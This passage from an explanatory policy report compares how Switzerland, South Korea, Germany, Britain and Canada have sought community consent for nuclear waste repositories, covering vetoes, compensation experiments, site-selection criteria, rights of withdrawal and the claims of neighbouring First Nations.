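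So the successful cases can't show whether a veto, a trusted regulator or a generous agreement would persuade a community with no nuclear history, or how much those things added in places that might have agreed anyway. A nuclear town also faces an unusual choice, since its spent fuel is often already in a pool nearby and will stay there if nobody builds a repository. Even the best evidence about non-nuclear towns is thin. Storuman, Malå and Tierp had no reactors and all refused, although Malå and Tierp came close to agreeing. Carlsbad, New Mexico, was a mining town when it invited a repository, but that repository was for a less radioactive kind of waste.

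### Switzerland removes the veto

Switzerland's first candidate was Wellenberg, a mountain in the village of Wolfenschiessen that would have held low- and intermediate-level waste. At a town meeting in 1994, the village's citizens accepted the project along with annual payments to the village. But the canton of Nidwalden controlled the right to dig there, and its voters had to approve the concession. In June 1995 about 52% of them rejected it. The developers then asked to dig only an exploratory tunnel. About 57% rejected that in September 2002, and the developers gave up the site.

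The village's consent was not enough without the canton's, just as Nye County's was not enough without Nevada's. The federal parliament responded by removing the canton's veto. Under the Nuclear Energy Act of 2003, in force since 2005, the federal government decides on a repository and parliament must approve the decision. Citizens can force a national referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Cantons and nearby communities are consulted throughout, but their consent is not required.

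In September 2022 Nagra, Switzerland's national waste cooperative, chose Nördlich Lägern, a rural area north of Zurich, for all of the country's radioactive waste, citing geological reasons. The surface facility would be in the municipality of Stadel, which has no nuclear plant. Nagra applied for a general licence in November 2024, and federal authorities are still reviewing the application. Any referendum would be national, so Stadel's residents would vote alongside millions of people who would rather have the waste in Stadel than near their own homes.

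Opposition so far has been milder than in Nidwalden. This is some evidence that a process can keep going without a veto, although nobody has yet had to override a determined refusal. Compensation is also less controversial than one might expect. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports a national survey in which 71% agreed that the host region should get a reward as long as it was not excessive.

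### The experiment in Wolfenschiessen

That result is a little surprising, because the best-known evidence that payment backfires comes from Wolfenschiessen. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents. Interviewers asked whether they would accept the repository at a town meeting if Nagra wanted to build it in their community, federal experts had examined the proposal, and parliament supported it. Of the residents, 50.8% said yes, 44.9% said no, and the rest did not mind where it went.

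The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that parliament would pay every resident of the host community a yearly sum. The offer was 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs (roughly $2,200 to $6,500), depending on the respondent. Acceptance fell to 24.6%, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. Everyone who refused then got a higher offer, up to about $8,700, but only one person switched to yes. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports a smaller drop, from 41.0% to 27.4%, in the economists' second survey, which covered 206 residents of other possible host communities.

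Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that money had displaced a sense of civic duty. Many residents thought that the country had to put its waste somewhere, and that accepting it was a decent thing to do. Once parliament offered to pay, accepting became a transaction, and people who would have accepted the waste out of duty did not want to do so for money. The economists also considered whether residents were holding out for a higher payment, but raising the offer hardly changed anything. Residents might also have taken the payment as a sign of danger, but few said so when asked.

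Simora, Frondel and Vance (2018), in *Does Financial Compensation Increase the Acceptance of Power Lines?*, set out the argument as a formula. A resident chooses a level of support *s* by weighing the expected material gain, the moral satisfaction of supporting the project, and the effort involved. If *r* is the payment, the effect of a slightly larger payment on support is

ds/dr = (p + m) / D

Here *p* is how much a little extra support raises the chance that the project goes ahead, and it is positive. The payment arrives only if the project goes ahead. *m* is how much the payment changes the moral satisfaction from that extra support, and *D* is a positive number that does not affect whether payment raises or lowers support. If payment does not change people's sense of duty, *m* is zero and payment raises support, as standard economics predicts. If payment reduces the satisfaction, *m*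 is negative, and payment lowers support whenever *m* is larger in size than *p*. The theory therefore allows either result, and we need evidence to know which to expect.

The Wolfenschiessen survey is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. The same people answered both questions in the same order, so the second may have sounded like a test of whether they could be bought. Saying no to an interviewer also had no consequences. A year later the village accepted the real project with compensation, although the money was for the village budget rather than for each resident.

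### Other tests of payment

Simora and colleagues avoided the problem of asking people twice by randomly varying the payment offered when they put a hypothetical referendum on a new power line to 6,568 German households. Support was 66.8% with no payment and 62.6% when each household would receive €100, €250 or €500 a year. The drop was statistically significant for the two smaller sums but not for €500. Payments to the community, which would have to spend the money on nature conservation, had no significant effect.

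The drop is far smaller than in Wolfenschiessen, and it disappears when the analysis leaves out city dwellers, who are unlikely to live beside a new power line. The reasons people gave also differ. Among those who turned down an offer and voted no, about 37% said they took the money as a bad sign about the project, while 10% said it was too little. In Germany, suspicion may explain at least as much of the drop as an offended sense of civic duty.

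Studies of whether payment increases support for nuclear waste facilities have had mixed results. Kunreuther and colleagues found that an annual payment did not significantly reduce Nevadans' opposition. A 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin, described in *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities*, gave limited evidence that incentives might increase local support. In the US Department of Energy's *Public Preferences Related to Consent Based Siting of Radioactive Waste Management Facilities* (2013), large payments to the host state and community increased support modestly. A randomised experiment by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, reported in *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (2022), was more favourable to payment. The prospect of a repository nearby made people less willing to support nuclear power, which suggests that some wanted the electricity without the waste, but economic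 incentives reduced this effect. The experiment combined the money with a local referendum, so residents would have been free to refuse the repository.

These studies don't show that payment generally destroys support for a repository. Small cash payments to individuals seem the most likely to reduce it. Money for a whole community does little harm to support and sometimes increases it, at least when people can still vote no. But nearly all of this evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions.

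### Four towns compete in South Korea

South Korea's government had failed for almost two decades to find a site for low- and intermediate-level waste. In 2003 the head of Buan county volunteered an island without asking the residents, and months of violent protest followed. In an unofficial referendum in February 2004, about 92% of those voting rejected the plan, and the government dropped it.

In 2005 South Korea's government passed a special law with different terms. Under the law, the host would get 300 billion won (roughly $300 million), a fee for the waste it received, and the headquarters of the state nuclear company, and spent fuel would go elsewhere. Any local government could apply, each applicant had to hold a referendum, and the place with the highest share of yes votes would win. Four towns and counties voted on 2 November 2005. Gyeongju, which already had a nuclear plant, won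 with 89.5%. Gunsan reached 84.4%, Yeongdeok 79.3% and Pohang 67.5%. The repository has been taking waste since 2015.

Money did not appear to drive out support in that campaign. Competition between the towns may have mattered, since a yes vote became a way to beat the neighbours to a prize and residents had less reason to think about whether they wanted the waste. The money was also for the town as a whole, and the facility was much less frightening because it would not take spent fuel.

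The vote is less convincing as evidence of consent. Local officials used public money to campaign hard for a yes, and opponents had far less to spend. Unusually many people voted by absentee ballot, and opponents alleged that officials had collected some of those ballots improperly. The contest also gave more weight to local support than to geology. Builders at Gyeongju later ran into weak rock and groundwater, which delayed the opening by several years. Residents had not known about those problems when they voted.

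### When payment limits the freedom to refuse

Whether payment lowers support is a separate question from whether it undermines consent. The people of Wolfenschiessen who turned down several thousand francs a year were free to refuse. Gyeongju's 89.5% yes vote shows that the offer was attractive, but doesn't by itself show that residents could realistically have said no.

Compensation, in the narrow sense, makes up for harm that the facility causes, such as lost property value or worn-out roads. A community that refuses the facility avoids that harm and loses nothing by forgoing the compensation, so the offer doesn't make it less free to refuse. If anything, consent is more doubtful without compensation, because the host is then asked to bear the harm for everyone else's benefit.

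Benefit-sharing, as in the Swedish agreement, goes further and leaves the host better off than before. Such an offer gives a community another option, and people don't ordinarily lose their freedom because someone offers them a good deal. The offer becomes a problem when the community badly needs what it provides, especially if other towns routinely get the same thing from the state. A council that can replace its failing clinic only by accepting radioactive waste has a formal choice but little real freedom to refuse. The remedy is to fund the clinic whether or not the council accepts the waste, and that decision belongs to the government, not the developer.

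A bribe sways the people making a decision without changing the merits of the decision. The clearest case is a secret payment to a mayor, which takes the choice away from everyone the mayor represents. A cash payment to each resident, made only if the town votes yes, is harder to classify. The offer is public, and voters may reasonably decide that the money outweighs the risk, but many people in Wolfenschiessen seem to have felt that someone was trying to buy their vote.

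The terms of an offer matter more here than its size. Nevada would have had to give up its right to object in return for its annual payments, so the payments were partly a price for that right. Money that a community receives for taking part in studies, and can keep if it leaves, helps it refuse, because it pays for the advice a council needs to do so. The Swedish agreement falls between the two. It guaranteed the losing candidate a share, so neither council had to win to benefit. But much of the money depended on the repository getting its permits, which gave Östhammar a financial reason to vote yes in 2020 and gave Oskarshamn a reason to hope that it would.

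## How did Germany and Britain restart searches that had failed?

Germany and Britain each picked a repository site without properly explaining the choice, and each had to abandon it. Germany then reopened the search to the whole country and wrote rules for narrowing it down, but it gave no community the power to refuse. Britain instead asked communities to volunteer and let them withdraw until a late stage.

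### Gorleben, from 1977 to 2012

In February 1977 Ernst Albrecht, the premier of Lower Saxony, named the village of Gorleben as the site for a national nuclear waste complex that would include a plant for reprocessing spent fuel and a repository in the salt dome below. Gorleben lies in a thinly populated farming district that then jutted into East Germany. The federal government had been considering three other places in the state, where farmers had protested. Albrecht's officials added Gorleben late and left little record of how they had compared it with the others, so people still argue about how much geology influenced the choice. A parliamentary inquiry later examined the 1983 decision to explore only Gorleben underground. It ended in 2013 with the governing and opposition parties reaching conflicting conclusions.

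In March 1979 local farmers drove their tractors to Hanover, the state capital, where about 100,000 people demonstrated. In May Albrecht gave up the reprocessing plant as politically unachievable, but work on the salt dome continued. Protesters occupied a drilling site for 33 days in 1980 before police cleared it. From 1995 to 2011 waste arrived by rail and road at a storage hall in Gorleben. Protesters blocked the route so persistently that a single shipment could require well over 10,000 police officers.

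A government of Social Democrats and Greens suspended the exploration in 2000. A conservative-led government resumed it in 2010, then stopped it in 2012. By then Germany had spent about €1.6 billion on the salt dome and still did not know whether it was suitable. Problems at Asse II, another salt mine in the same state, had made matters worse. Groundwater was leaking into the mine, which held low- and intermediate-level waste, and the authorities now plan to remove the waste.

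Two events in 2011 made a new search possible in Germany. After the Fukushima accident, the country decided to close all its reactors, so opponents of nuclear power no longer had to fear that a repository would help keep the plants running. The other states had been content to leave the problem to Lower Saxony, but then Winfried Kretschmann, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, offered to let a new search include his state.

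### A blank map and published criteria

The German parliament passed the Site Selection Act in 2013 with the votes of every party except the Left. The Act stopped further shipments to Gorleben and set up a commission of politicians, scientists and representatives of industry, unions, churches and environmental groups to work out the details. Parliament used the commission's report to rewrite the Act in 2017.

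The search starts from what Germans call a "white map", on which every part of the country is a candidate. The aim is the site with the best possible safety for a million years, in salt, clay or crystalline rock such as granite. The Act sets out three kinds of geological criteria:

- Exclusion criteria remove an area outright. ZDFheute's *Atommüll* mentions mining districts and places with past volcanic activity or a risk of earthquakes.
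- Minimum requirements apply to what remains. The repository must lie at least 300 metres down, for example, and the rock enclosing it must be thick and almost impermeable.
- Eleven weighing criteria then rank the surviving areas against one another. Matters such as the distance to housing count only where geology leaves areas roughly level.

The state-owned Federal Company for Radioactive Waste Disposal (BGE) reapplies the criteria as the evidence improves. In the first phase it uses only existing data. In the second it surveys a few regions from the surface with boreholes and seismic measurements, and in the third it explores at least two sites underground. After each phase a separate regulator, the Federal Office for the Safety of Nuclear Waste Management (BASE), reviews BGE's proposal, and the federal parliament decides by law which places remain in the search.

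Parliament set these criteria before BGE applied them to any place, much as the Blue Ribbon Commission wanted American regulators to set safety standards before considering specific sites.

The hardest question was whether the search should include Gorleben. Many of its opponents wanted parliament to exclude it because they did not believe officials could judge a site fairly after spending so much money on it. BUND, the main environmental group on the commission, voted against the final report partly for this reason. But other states were unlikely to accept a search that exempted one place for political reasons. The Act therefore kept Gorleben in the search on the same terms as everywhere else.

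### What a region can do without a veto

No municipality, district or state can block the German repository. The Act offers them other powers.

A national oversight committee watches the whole process and can inspect the files of BGE and BASE. It has 18 seats. The two chambers of parliament elect 12 respected public figures, who may not hold political office or have an economic interest in the outcome. The other six are ordinary citizens, at least two of them young. Organisers contact people at random and invite those who are interested to meetings, where participants nominate candidates. The committee can only advise. Because of the random selection, some members owe their seats to no party or interest group, which probably makes the committee's criticism more credible.

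Once BGE proposes regions for surface exploration, BASE will set up a regional conference in each. Residents aged 16 or over can attend the full assembly. A smaller group, split equally between citizens, local governments and civic organisations, runs the conference. The conference can hire its own experts. If it thinks BGE has made a mistake, it can demand a re-examination, once per proposal and within six months. BASE must deal with the demand before it sends its recommendation to the government. Later, municipalities and residents can argue in the Federal Administrative Court that the authorities have broken the Act.

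A demand for re-examination gives a region more influence than a hearing does, because the regulator must answer a specific complaint. It is still a form of consultation. A regional conference may change the result by showing that BGE has misread a borehole, but not wanting the waste is not a valid argument under the Act.

There is a serious case for denying communities a veto. Germany has the waste whether or not anyone agrees to take it, and if one region has clearly better rock, a veto there would push the waste into worse rock elsewhere and expose other people to a larger risk. But the people around Gorleben had no veto either, and they still made the project so slow and expensive that it failed. The new search depends on people resisting less when they can see why their region was chosen.

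### From half the country to less than 5%

BGE's first results, published in September 2020, identified 90 potentially suitable areas covering 54% of Germany, but Gorleben was not one of them (World Nuclear News, *Germany narrows search for radioactive waste repository location*, 2026). The salt dome had scored badly partly because the layers above it protect it too little, a weakness critics had pointed out since the early 1980s. BGE is now closing the mine (BGE, 2025).

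This is the best evidence so far that the new process works. Germany gave up a half-explored site that it had already paid for because of criteria it had set beforehand. The result also upset states that had counted on being excluded. Bavaria's governing parties had declared the state unsuitable in their 2018 coalition agreement, but BGE's list included much of it.

The timetable has fared much worse. The Act aimed for a decision on the site by 2031, but in 2022 BGE said it would need until somewhere between 2046 and 2068. A report that BASE commissioned in 2024 found that the search could run into the 2070s, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany narrows nuclear waste repository search to under 5% of its land* (2026). About 1,900 large containers of waste now sit in 16 storage halls. The halls' licences start to run out in 2034, but the delay means that nearby towns will have the waste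 for decades longer than they were told.

Since 2024 BGE has published its working results every year. It puts each area through four successive safety tests and drops any area, or part of one, that fails. By November 2025 about a quarter of Germany remained under consideration. By October 2026 it was less than 5%, in 36 areas across the south, east, north and north-west. Paul (2026), in *Endlagersuche*, mentions the Bavarian Forest and the Harz mountains as possible locations. Saarland, Rhineland-Palatinate, Saxony, Berlin and Hesse, five of the 16 states, have no remaining areas.

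Anyone can look up their postcode on BGE's online map. It shows unsuitable areas in orange, poor ones in yellow, and acceptable but not outstanding ones in green. BGE continues to examine only the best areas, shown in turquoise. These ratings are not final, because only parliament can formally rule an area out. BGE intends to propose between five and ten regions by the end of 2027.

Carsten Schneider, the environment minister, wants to speed up the search. According to ZDFheute, the government will remove the 2031 date from the Act and aim to find a site by 2050 at the latest, and Schneider planned to take a bill to the cabinet before the end of 2026. In September the national oversight committee asked for target dates in the law and a very transparent drafting process, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Endlagersuche* (2026) reports. The committee has reason to worry about how the government shortens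 the search, because doing so may reduce the studies or the chances to object that the regions received in place of a veto.

### Britain asks for volunteers

Britain's earlier search failed at Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the coast of west Cumbria that stores most of the country's worst waste. Nirex, the nuclear industry's waste company, chose the site in the early 1990s from a list it kept secret until 2005. Cumbria County Council refused permission for an underground laboratory, and the government upheld the refusal in 1997 after a public inquiry heard serious doubts about whether the rock was suitable.

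An independent committee advised the government in 2006 to look for willing communities instead. In June 2008 the government invited councils anywhere in England and Wales to express an interest, without committing themselves. The British Geological Survey would then rule out obviously unsuitable ground, and the council would decide whether to join the search itself. That search would start with desk studies and move on to boreholes. A community could withdraw until underground work began.

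Only west Cumbria took up the invitation. Shepway, a district in Kent, considered it in 2012 but backed out after most residents who responded to a consultation opposed it. Three councils in Cumbria expressed interest: Copeland, the borough that contains Sellafield; Allerdale, the borough to its north; and the county council. They formed a partnership with unions, farmers, the national park authority and other local bodies, and spent three years studying the question. In a 2012 poll for the partnership, 68% of people in Copeland favoured moving to the next stage, as did about half of those in Allerdale and in the rest of the county.

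### Why the county could stop it

On 30 January 2013 the executive committees of the three councils voted on whether to enter the search itself. Copeland voted yes by six to one, and Allerdale also voted yes. The county's cabinet voted no by seven to three, which ended the process in west Cumbria.

The county's refusal was decisive because the government and the three councils had agreed that the search would go ahead in a borough only if both the borough and the county said yes. The rule was reasonable because the county was responsible for roads and waste planning, and a repository would affect areas well beyond one borough. But it meant that seven people could overrule Copeland, which most wanted the project and had about 70,000 of the county's 500,000 residents. Nye County in Nevada and the village of Wolfenschiessen in Switzerland had the same experience.

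Eddie Martin, the leader of Cumbria's county council, objected that Cumbria did not have the best geology in the country and said the government should look for the safest place rather than the easiest. The council's cabinet also feared for the Lake District, whose tourism depends on its reputation. Councillors were not sure they could withdraw later, because ministers had not yet put the promised right of withdrawal into law. They asked the government to spend money on better surface storage at Sellafield in the meantime.

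The vote was only about starting desk studies, and in principle the county could have agreed and withdrawn later. Its cabinet refused partly because it doubted that it really could withdraw, which shows how much the legal form of a promise matters.

Martin's geological objection is more fundamental because it applies to any search that begins with volunteers. The partnership had formed in Cumbria because Sellafield was there, and nobody had compared Cumbria's rock with the rest of the country's. Supporters answered, correctly, that desk studies and boreholes were the way to find out whether the rock was good enough, but studies of Cumbria alone could not show whether rock elsewhere was better.

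### The rules of 2018

The government tried again in December 2018 with new rules for England. The rules changed who can start the process, who can end it and how the community makes its final decision.

Anyone, including a landowner or a business, can now open a discussion with the developer. If the area looks promising, the developer and local people form a community partnership, which at least one of the main local councils must join. The partnership shares out up to £1 million a year for local projects, rising to £2.5 million once deep drilling begins. If the community withdraws from the process, it keeps the money it has received.

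The councils in the partnership have the right to withdraw until a test of public support, in which the people of the potential host community say whether they are willing to have the repository. The councils choose when to hold the test, which can be a referendum, a consultation or a poll. The developer cannot apply for planning permission without a positive result. After a positive result, the community no longer has a right to withdraw.

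This is clearer than the 2008 process, and it lets residents make the final decision rather than an executive committee. The test still has weaknesses, because a consultation measures only the views of people who reply, and a poll can include people who have hardly thought about the matter. The councils also choose the date, so they can wait until support looks high.

The rules also make it harder for one council to stop a search that another wants. In Cumbria, a separate reform removed this problem in 2023, when the government abolished the county council and the boroughs. A single new authority, Cumberland Council, now covers all of western Cumbria, with no county council above it to block a search.

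### Five areas become two

Five areas entered the new process. Nuclear Waste Services, the state developer, dropped Allerdale in 2023 because the area had too little suitable rock. South Holderness in Yorkshire joined in early 2024, and the local council voted to pull out about a month later.

Theddlethorpe, on the Lincolnshire coast, stayed in the search for several years. The original idea was to use a disused gas terminal as the entrance to a repository under the seabed. In January 2025 the developer said it now preferred open farmland some miles inland, near villages that had not expected to be involved. Opposition grew quickly. The district council withdrew that spring, and in June the county council, under new political leadership, voted unanimously to do the same, which ended the search there. Lincolnshire had agreed to discuss an old industrial site, and it used its right to withdraw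 when the proposal changed. This is a good argument for letting that right last as long as possible.

The two areas left, Mid Copeland and South Copeland, are in west Cumbria. nuclear-news' *Special investigation* (2026) quotes the nuclear regulator confirming that no site has yet been identified. The developer is looking at rock beneath the seabed, with surface buildings on land near Seascale or Haverigg.

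Local support is uncertain in both partnerships. In March 2025 mariannewildart published a petition asking Cumberland Council to let all its elected members vote on whether to remain in them (*Massive Mine Shafts and Nuclear Dump For Cumbria Coast?*, 2025). In July 2026 environmental groups left the South Copeland partnership (Cavanagh, *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks*, 2026). Their departure has no legal effect, because only a council can withdraw the area. But it weakens the partnership's claim to speak for the community, since the partnership now hears less from opponents of the project.

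The next step is deep drilling, which needs a decision from the energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh. Nuclear Waste Services recommended in May 2026 which area or areas should go forward. By late November the government had neither published nor acted on the recommendation, according to *What next for UK's nuclear waste disposal plans?* (Cooper, 2026). David Moore, the councillor whose ward includes Sellafield, said that ministers had promised an answer before the summer and that residents might "get frustrated and walk away". The leader of Cumberland Council has also pressed for a decision.

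Cost may be part of the reason for the delay. Cooper gives an estimate of £20 billion to £53 billion at 2017–18 prices, and says the government's infrastructure reviewers have rated the project "red", meaning it has significant problems to resolve. The nuclear regulator has noted that spending decisions are slowing the work. *Uncertainty over West Cumbria nuclear waste plan continues* (Cavanagh, 2026) reports that filling the repository with existing waste could take until 2150. A community can say no at almost every stage of the British process, but it cannot make the government act if it wants to continue.

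### Geology first or volunteers first

Britain first asked for volunteers 18 years ago and Germany passed its Act 13 years ago, but neither has drilled a deep borehole for its new search. Britain expects to take 10 to 15 years to choose a site and could be burying waste in the 2050s, when Germany would only just have chosen a location. But the British schedule assumes that at least one of two neighbouring areas has good rock and stays willing. If both drop out, Britain has to start again, as it did in 2013, whereas Germany can lose any one of its 36 areas and continue.

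Germany should also end up with better rock, because it is comparing sites across the whole country, while Britain is checking only the places that volunteered. How much this matters depends on how many places would be safe enough. Any British site must satisfy regulators, however keen the community is, and in Finland Posiva judged all four of its finalists geologically suitable. If plenty of sites pass, looking for the best one takes decades and gains little, while the waste sits in surface stores that are more exposed to accidents and attack. If few pass, a search among volunteers may never find one, or the developer may be tempted to convince itself that mediocre rock is good enough. It is mildly reassuring that the developer turned down Allerdale, a willing area.

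Comparing sites across the whole country also helps officials answer a question every host asks: why does the facility have to be here? German officials will be able to point to the criteria and to the areas that did worse on them. In Copeland, the reasons are that the waste is already nearby and the other candidates withdrew.

British communities can refuse a repository, which German regions cannot do however strongly their people object. Cumbria, South Holderness and Lincolnshire all said no, and the government accepted each decision. Copeland has less choice than it appears, because about 80% of the country's most hazardous waste is at Sellafield. If residents refuse a repository, that waste stays there on the surface, at least until another place takes it.

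The two countries are harder to compare on trust. Dropping Gorleben was convincing because the German state lost money and pride by doing it. But hardly anyone in Germany has yet had to live with being chosen. When half the country was under consideration, few people felt singled out. At the end of 2027 BGE will name a handful of regions, and everyone else will have a reason to want the search to finish there, as the other American states did once Congress had settled on Nevada. Published criteria make it harder for a majority in parliament to force the site on one region, but they don't remove the temptation. In Britain, the right of withdrawal has become more believable each time the government has accepted a refusal. People in west Cumbria now doubt instead that the government can finish what it started.

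A country can combine the two approaches by screening for good rock and then asking for volunteers within the suitable areas. Britain came close in 2018, when the developer published a survey of the geology of England, Wales and Northern Ireland, but the survey ruled no area out. Germany could ask its last few regions whether any would agree to host. But under the present Act a willing region would gain no preference, because parliament must choose the safest site even if the second-safest is nearly as good and its region would agree.

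## Who has to agree when several communities are affected? The case of Canada

In Cumbria, the rules let the county block the repository that one of its boroughs wanted. Canada has faced a similar conflict, but between neighbours with no authority over one another. In 2024 it chose a site for its spent nuclear fuel with the agreement of one township and one First Nation (an Indigenous community with its own government). Other towns and First Nations in the region object that the repository affects them too.

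### A sound plan without public support

In the 1990s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, a state-owned company, proposed burying spent fuel deep in the granite of the Canadian Shield. It named no site, because the government wanted to settle the concept first. A federal panel led by Blair Seaborn held hearings in five provinces. In 1998 the panel reported that, for such an early stage, the company had on balance shown the concept to be technically safe. But the plan lacked broad public support, and the panel advised against looking for a site until it had that support. The panel also recommended that an agency independent of the industry take over the project.

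Parliament did not follow that last recommendation. In 2002 it gave the job to the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit that the nuclear utilities set up and pay for. The NWMO spent three years asking the public and Indigenous peoples about the options, which included leaving the fuel at the reactors. It recommended "adaptive phased management", and the government adopted the plan in 2007, according to the Government of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository*.

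The plan proceeds in stages toward a repository. The NWMO reviews the plan before starting each stage, so it can slow down or change the design if the science or public opinion shifts. It will keep the fuel retrievable for a long period after placing it. It also promised to build only where the hosts are informed and willing. Canada's hosts rely on that promise and on the plan the government chose, whereas Finland's municipalities have a veto written into law.

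### From 22 communities to two areas

The search began in 2010, and by 2012, 22 communities in Ontario and Saskatchewan had come forward to learn more, according to the NWMO's *How we selected the site*. The first was Ignace, a township of about 1,200 people northwest of Lake Superior. The NWMO's *Activities in the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation-Ignace area* shows that the township's council had to request each of the early studies. The council asked for a screening based on existing geological data in August 2010 and a fuller desk study in November 2011. The NWMO later surveyed the area from the air, and between 2017 and 2022 it drilled six boreholes, each a kilometre long, into a granite body called the Revell Batholith.

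According to *What is next for Canada's deep geological repository project?* (Gierszewski, 2025), only two areas remained under consideration by 2020. One was around South Bruce, a farming municipality near Lake Huron. Each area contained a municipality and a First Nation, and the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) said it would not pick a site unless both were willing. It let each community design its own way of deciding.

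Ignace's council unanimously approved a hosting agreement in March 2024. Residents voted afterwards, when they could see what the township would get. The Narwhal, an environmental news outlet, reports that 77% of those who took part voted yes. In July, the council confirmed that the township was willing to host.

South Bruce also had a proposed agreement when it held its referendum in October 2024. The yes side won by 1,604 votes to 1,526, or 51.2% to 48.8%. If 40 yes voters had voted no, the municipality would have refused.

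Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation has roughly 1,000 members, about 200 of whom live on its reserve. Its members voted in November 2024, and the nation announced a yes on the 18th. It added that the vote "does not signify approval of the project" and only allowed the next phase of studies to begin. The developer's press release that day was titled *Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation confirms it is a willing host community* (NWMO, 2024), which is easy to read as a final yes. The nation is now using its own regulatory process, grounded in Anishinaabe law, to review the repository and decide on it (ReNew Canada, *NWMO submits Initial Project Description for Canada’s deep geological repository*).

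Saugeen Ojibway Nation, made up of two First Nations in the South Bruce area, never decided whether to accept the repository. In January 2020 its members had already voted 1,058 to 170 against a separate repository for less radioactive waste beside the Bruce nuclear plant. Ontario Power Generation, the utility behind that project, had promised not to build without the nation's support, and it gave up the project even though the local municipality was willing.

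On 28 November 2024 the NWMO chose the Revell site. Its spokesperson told The Narwhal that both sites were technically suitable, but that the organization "didn't see a path to an agreement" with Saugeen Ojibway Nation. So an undecided First Nation had the same effect as one that refused, and South Bruce was not chosen even though it had agreed.

### What the hosts receive

Ignace's agreement is worth about C$170 million over roughly 80 years. The township received a C$10 million lump sum under it in May 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society article *Canada* (2026). South Bruce would have received about C$418 million over 138 years. It got C$8 million for taking part and being willing to host.

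Wabigoon Lake has not published its terms, though its members received payouts in March 2025 from a "milestone payment" to the nation. A First Nation has the same reasons as any other government to keep a negotiation private, but secrecy makes it harder for neighbours to judge whether the hosts are being paid for burdens that others will share.

### The neighbours who had no vote

The site is 21 km from Wabigoon Lake and 43 km from the town of Ignace, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project*. It lies outside the township's boundary. Ignace became a host because it volunteered in 2010, before anyone knew where the NWMO would find suitable rock.

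The small settlements of Borups Corners and Dyment are closer, but they are in unorganised territory and have no municipal council that could have made an agreement. In a comment to the federal assessors, Art Borups Corners (2026) warned that the process risked "disenfranchising" these neighbours, who lack the staff to interpret thousands of pages of nuclear documents.

Other First Nations have a stronger legal claim to a say. The site is in the territory of Treaty 3, an 1873 agreement with the Crown that covers 28 First Nations today. Grassy Narrows opposes the repository. It is downstream and has suffered for decades from mercury that a Dryden paper mill put into the river. Eagle Lake First Nation went to the Federal Court soon after the selection, arguing that the site is also in its territory and that the NWMO had wrongly refused to treat it as a host.

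The developer chose which communities counted as hosts, and Eagle Lake's case points to this as a weakness in the process. But Wabigoon Lake can fairly reply to its neighbours that if all 28 nations had to agree, any one of them could overrule a nation that lives close to the site and has made its own decision, much as Utah overruled the Skull Valley Band.

Communities along the transport routes had no vote either. Most of the fuel is at reactors in southern Ontario, more than 1,000 km away, and moving it would take decades. The NWMO filed a plain-language summary of its transport plans in March 2026, according to its *Regulatory process*. Requiring consent from every town along the highway would probably be unworkable, because any one of them could stop the project over a risk much smaller than the one the host communities bear.

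Dryden has a stronger complaint, because the NWMO's own studies predict "significant socioeconomic effects" there but the city has no hosting agreement. It has about 7,400 people, six times as many as Ignace, and provides services for the surrounding region. In October 2026 its council decided to ask the federal government not to fast-track the project, though it did not oppose the repository itself. Its mayor, Jack Harrison, said that the NWMO had not adequately dealt with the effects on the city. Dryden seems to want a binding agreement rather than a veto, but the siting process doesn't entitle it to such an agreement.

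### Would faster approval change what the hosts agreed to?

Dryden was objecting to a proposal to list the repository under the Building Canada Act of 2025, which lets the federal cabinet list projects as being in the national interest. The government began considering the listing in June 2026. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act* (2026), a listing would give "immediate, upfront confidence" that certain key federal permits will follow, subject to conditions.

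A government spokesperson said that under the new law, the federal review would consider how the project should proceed, and no longer whether it should. Prokopchuk (2026) reports in *Canadian nuclear site question would become ‘how’ not ‘whether’ under new law* that officials had earlier told residents at public meetings that the project was not a done deal. The impact assessment formally began only in July 2026. The NWMO expects public hearings in 2029, a decision in 2030 and the start of construction in 2033.

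The cabinet has not yet listed the repository. The government's September notice gave the public until 26 October to comment (Rinne, 2026, *Feds publish notice to list nuclear waste project under Building Canada Act*). A second notice, on 31 October, extended the deadline to 15 January 2027, according to Melgund Recreation's *Ottawa Extends Public Consultation on Nuclear Waste Project Designation* (2026).

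The Act leaves nuclear safety law in place, so *Canada* (2026), a statement from the campaign group We the Nuclear Free North, goes too far when it warns that a listing would guarantee approval even without evidence that the repository is safe. But a listing would change what the hosts agreed to. Both agreed to let the project enter a review that could still have ended in a federal refusal, and Wabigoon Lake said explicitly that it had not approved the repository. If the cabinet settles the main question before that review, the project can hardly fail it.

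The government can answer that both hosts are willing and that Wabigoon Lake's own review continues. That review protects the First Nation only if the NWMO and the cabinet would accept a refusal. The Building Canada Act requires the government to consult Indigenous peoples before it lists a project, but not to obtain their consent.

Dryden may have more to lose from a listing than the hosts. It has no contract, and the federal review is one of the few places where it can press for one. Once approval is nearly certain, the NWMO has less reason to pay for the city's support. The Major Projects Office, which coordinates these projects, says it would develop conditions to mitigate or offset harmful effects. A listing also might not save much time, since nine First Nations have gone to court over the listing of an oil pipeline, according to NetNewsLedger's *Pacific Link Pipeline Faces Eight Federal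 Court Challenges from First Nations* (2026).

### Free, prior and informed consent in court

Free, prior and informed consent, the standard in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, means that people agree without coercion, before the decision, and knowing what it involves. Article 29 of the declaration applies this standard to storing or disposing of hazardous materials on Indigenous peoples' lands or territories. A 2021 Canadian law commits the federal government to bringing its laws into line with the declaration. Courts are still working out what that commitment means, including in an important test case over another nuclear waste facility.

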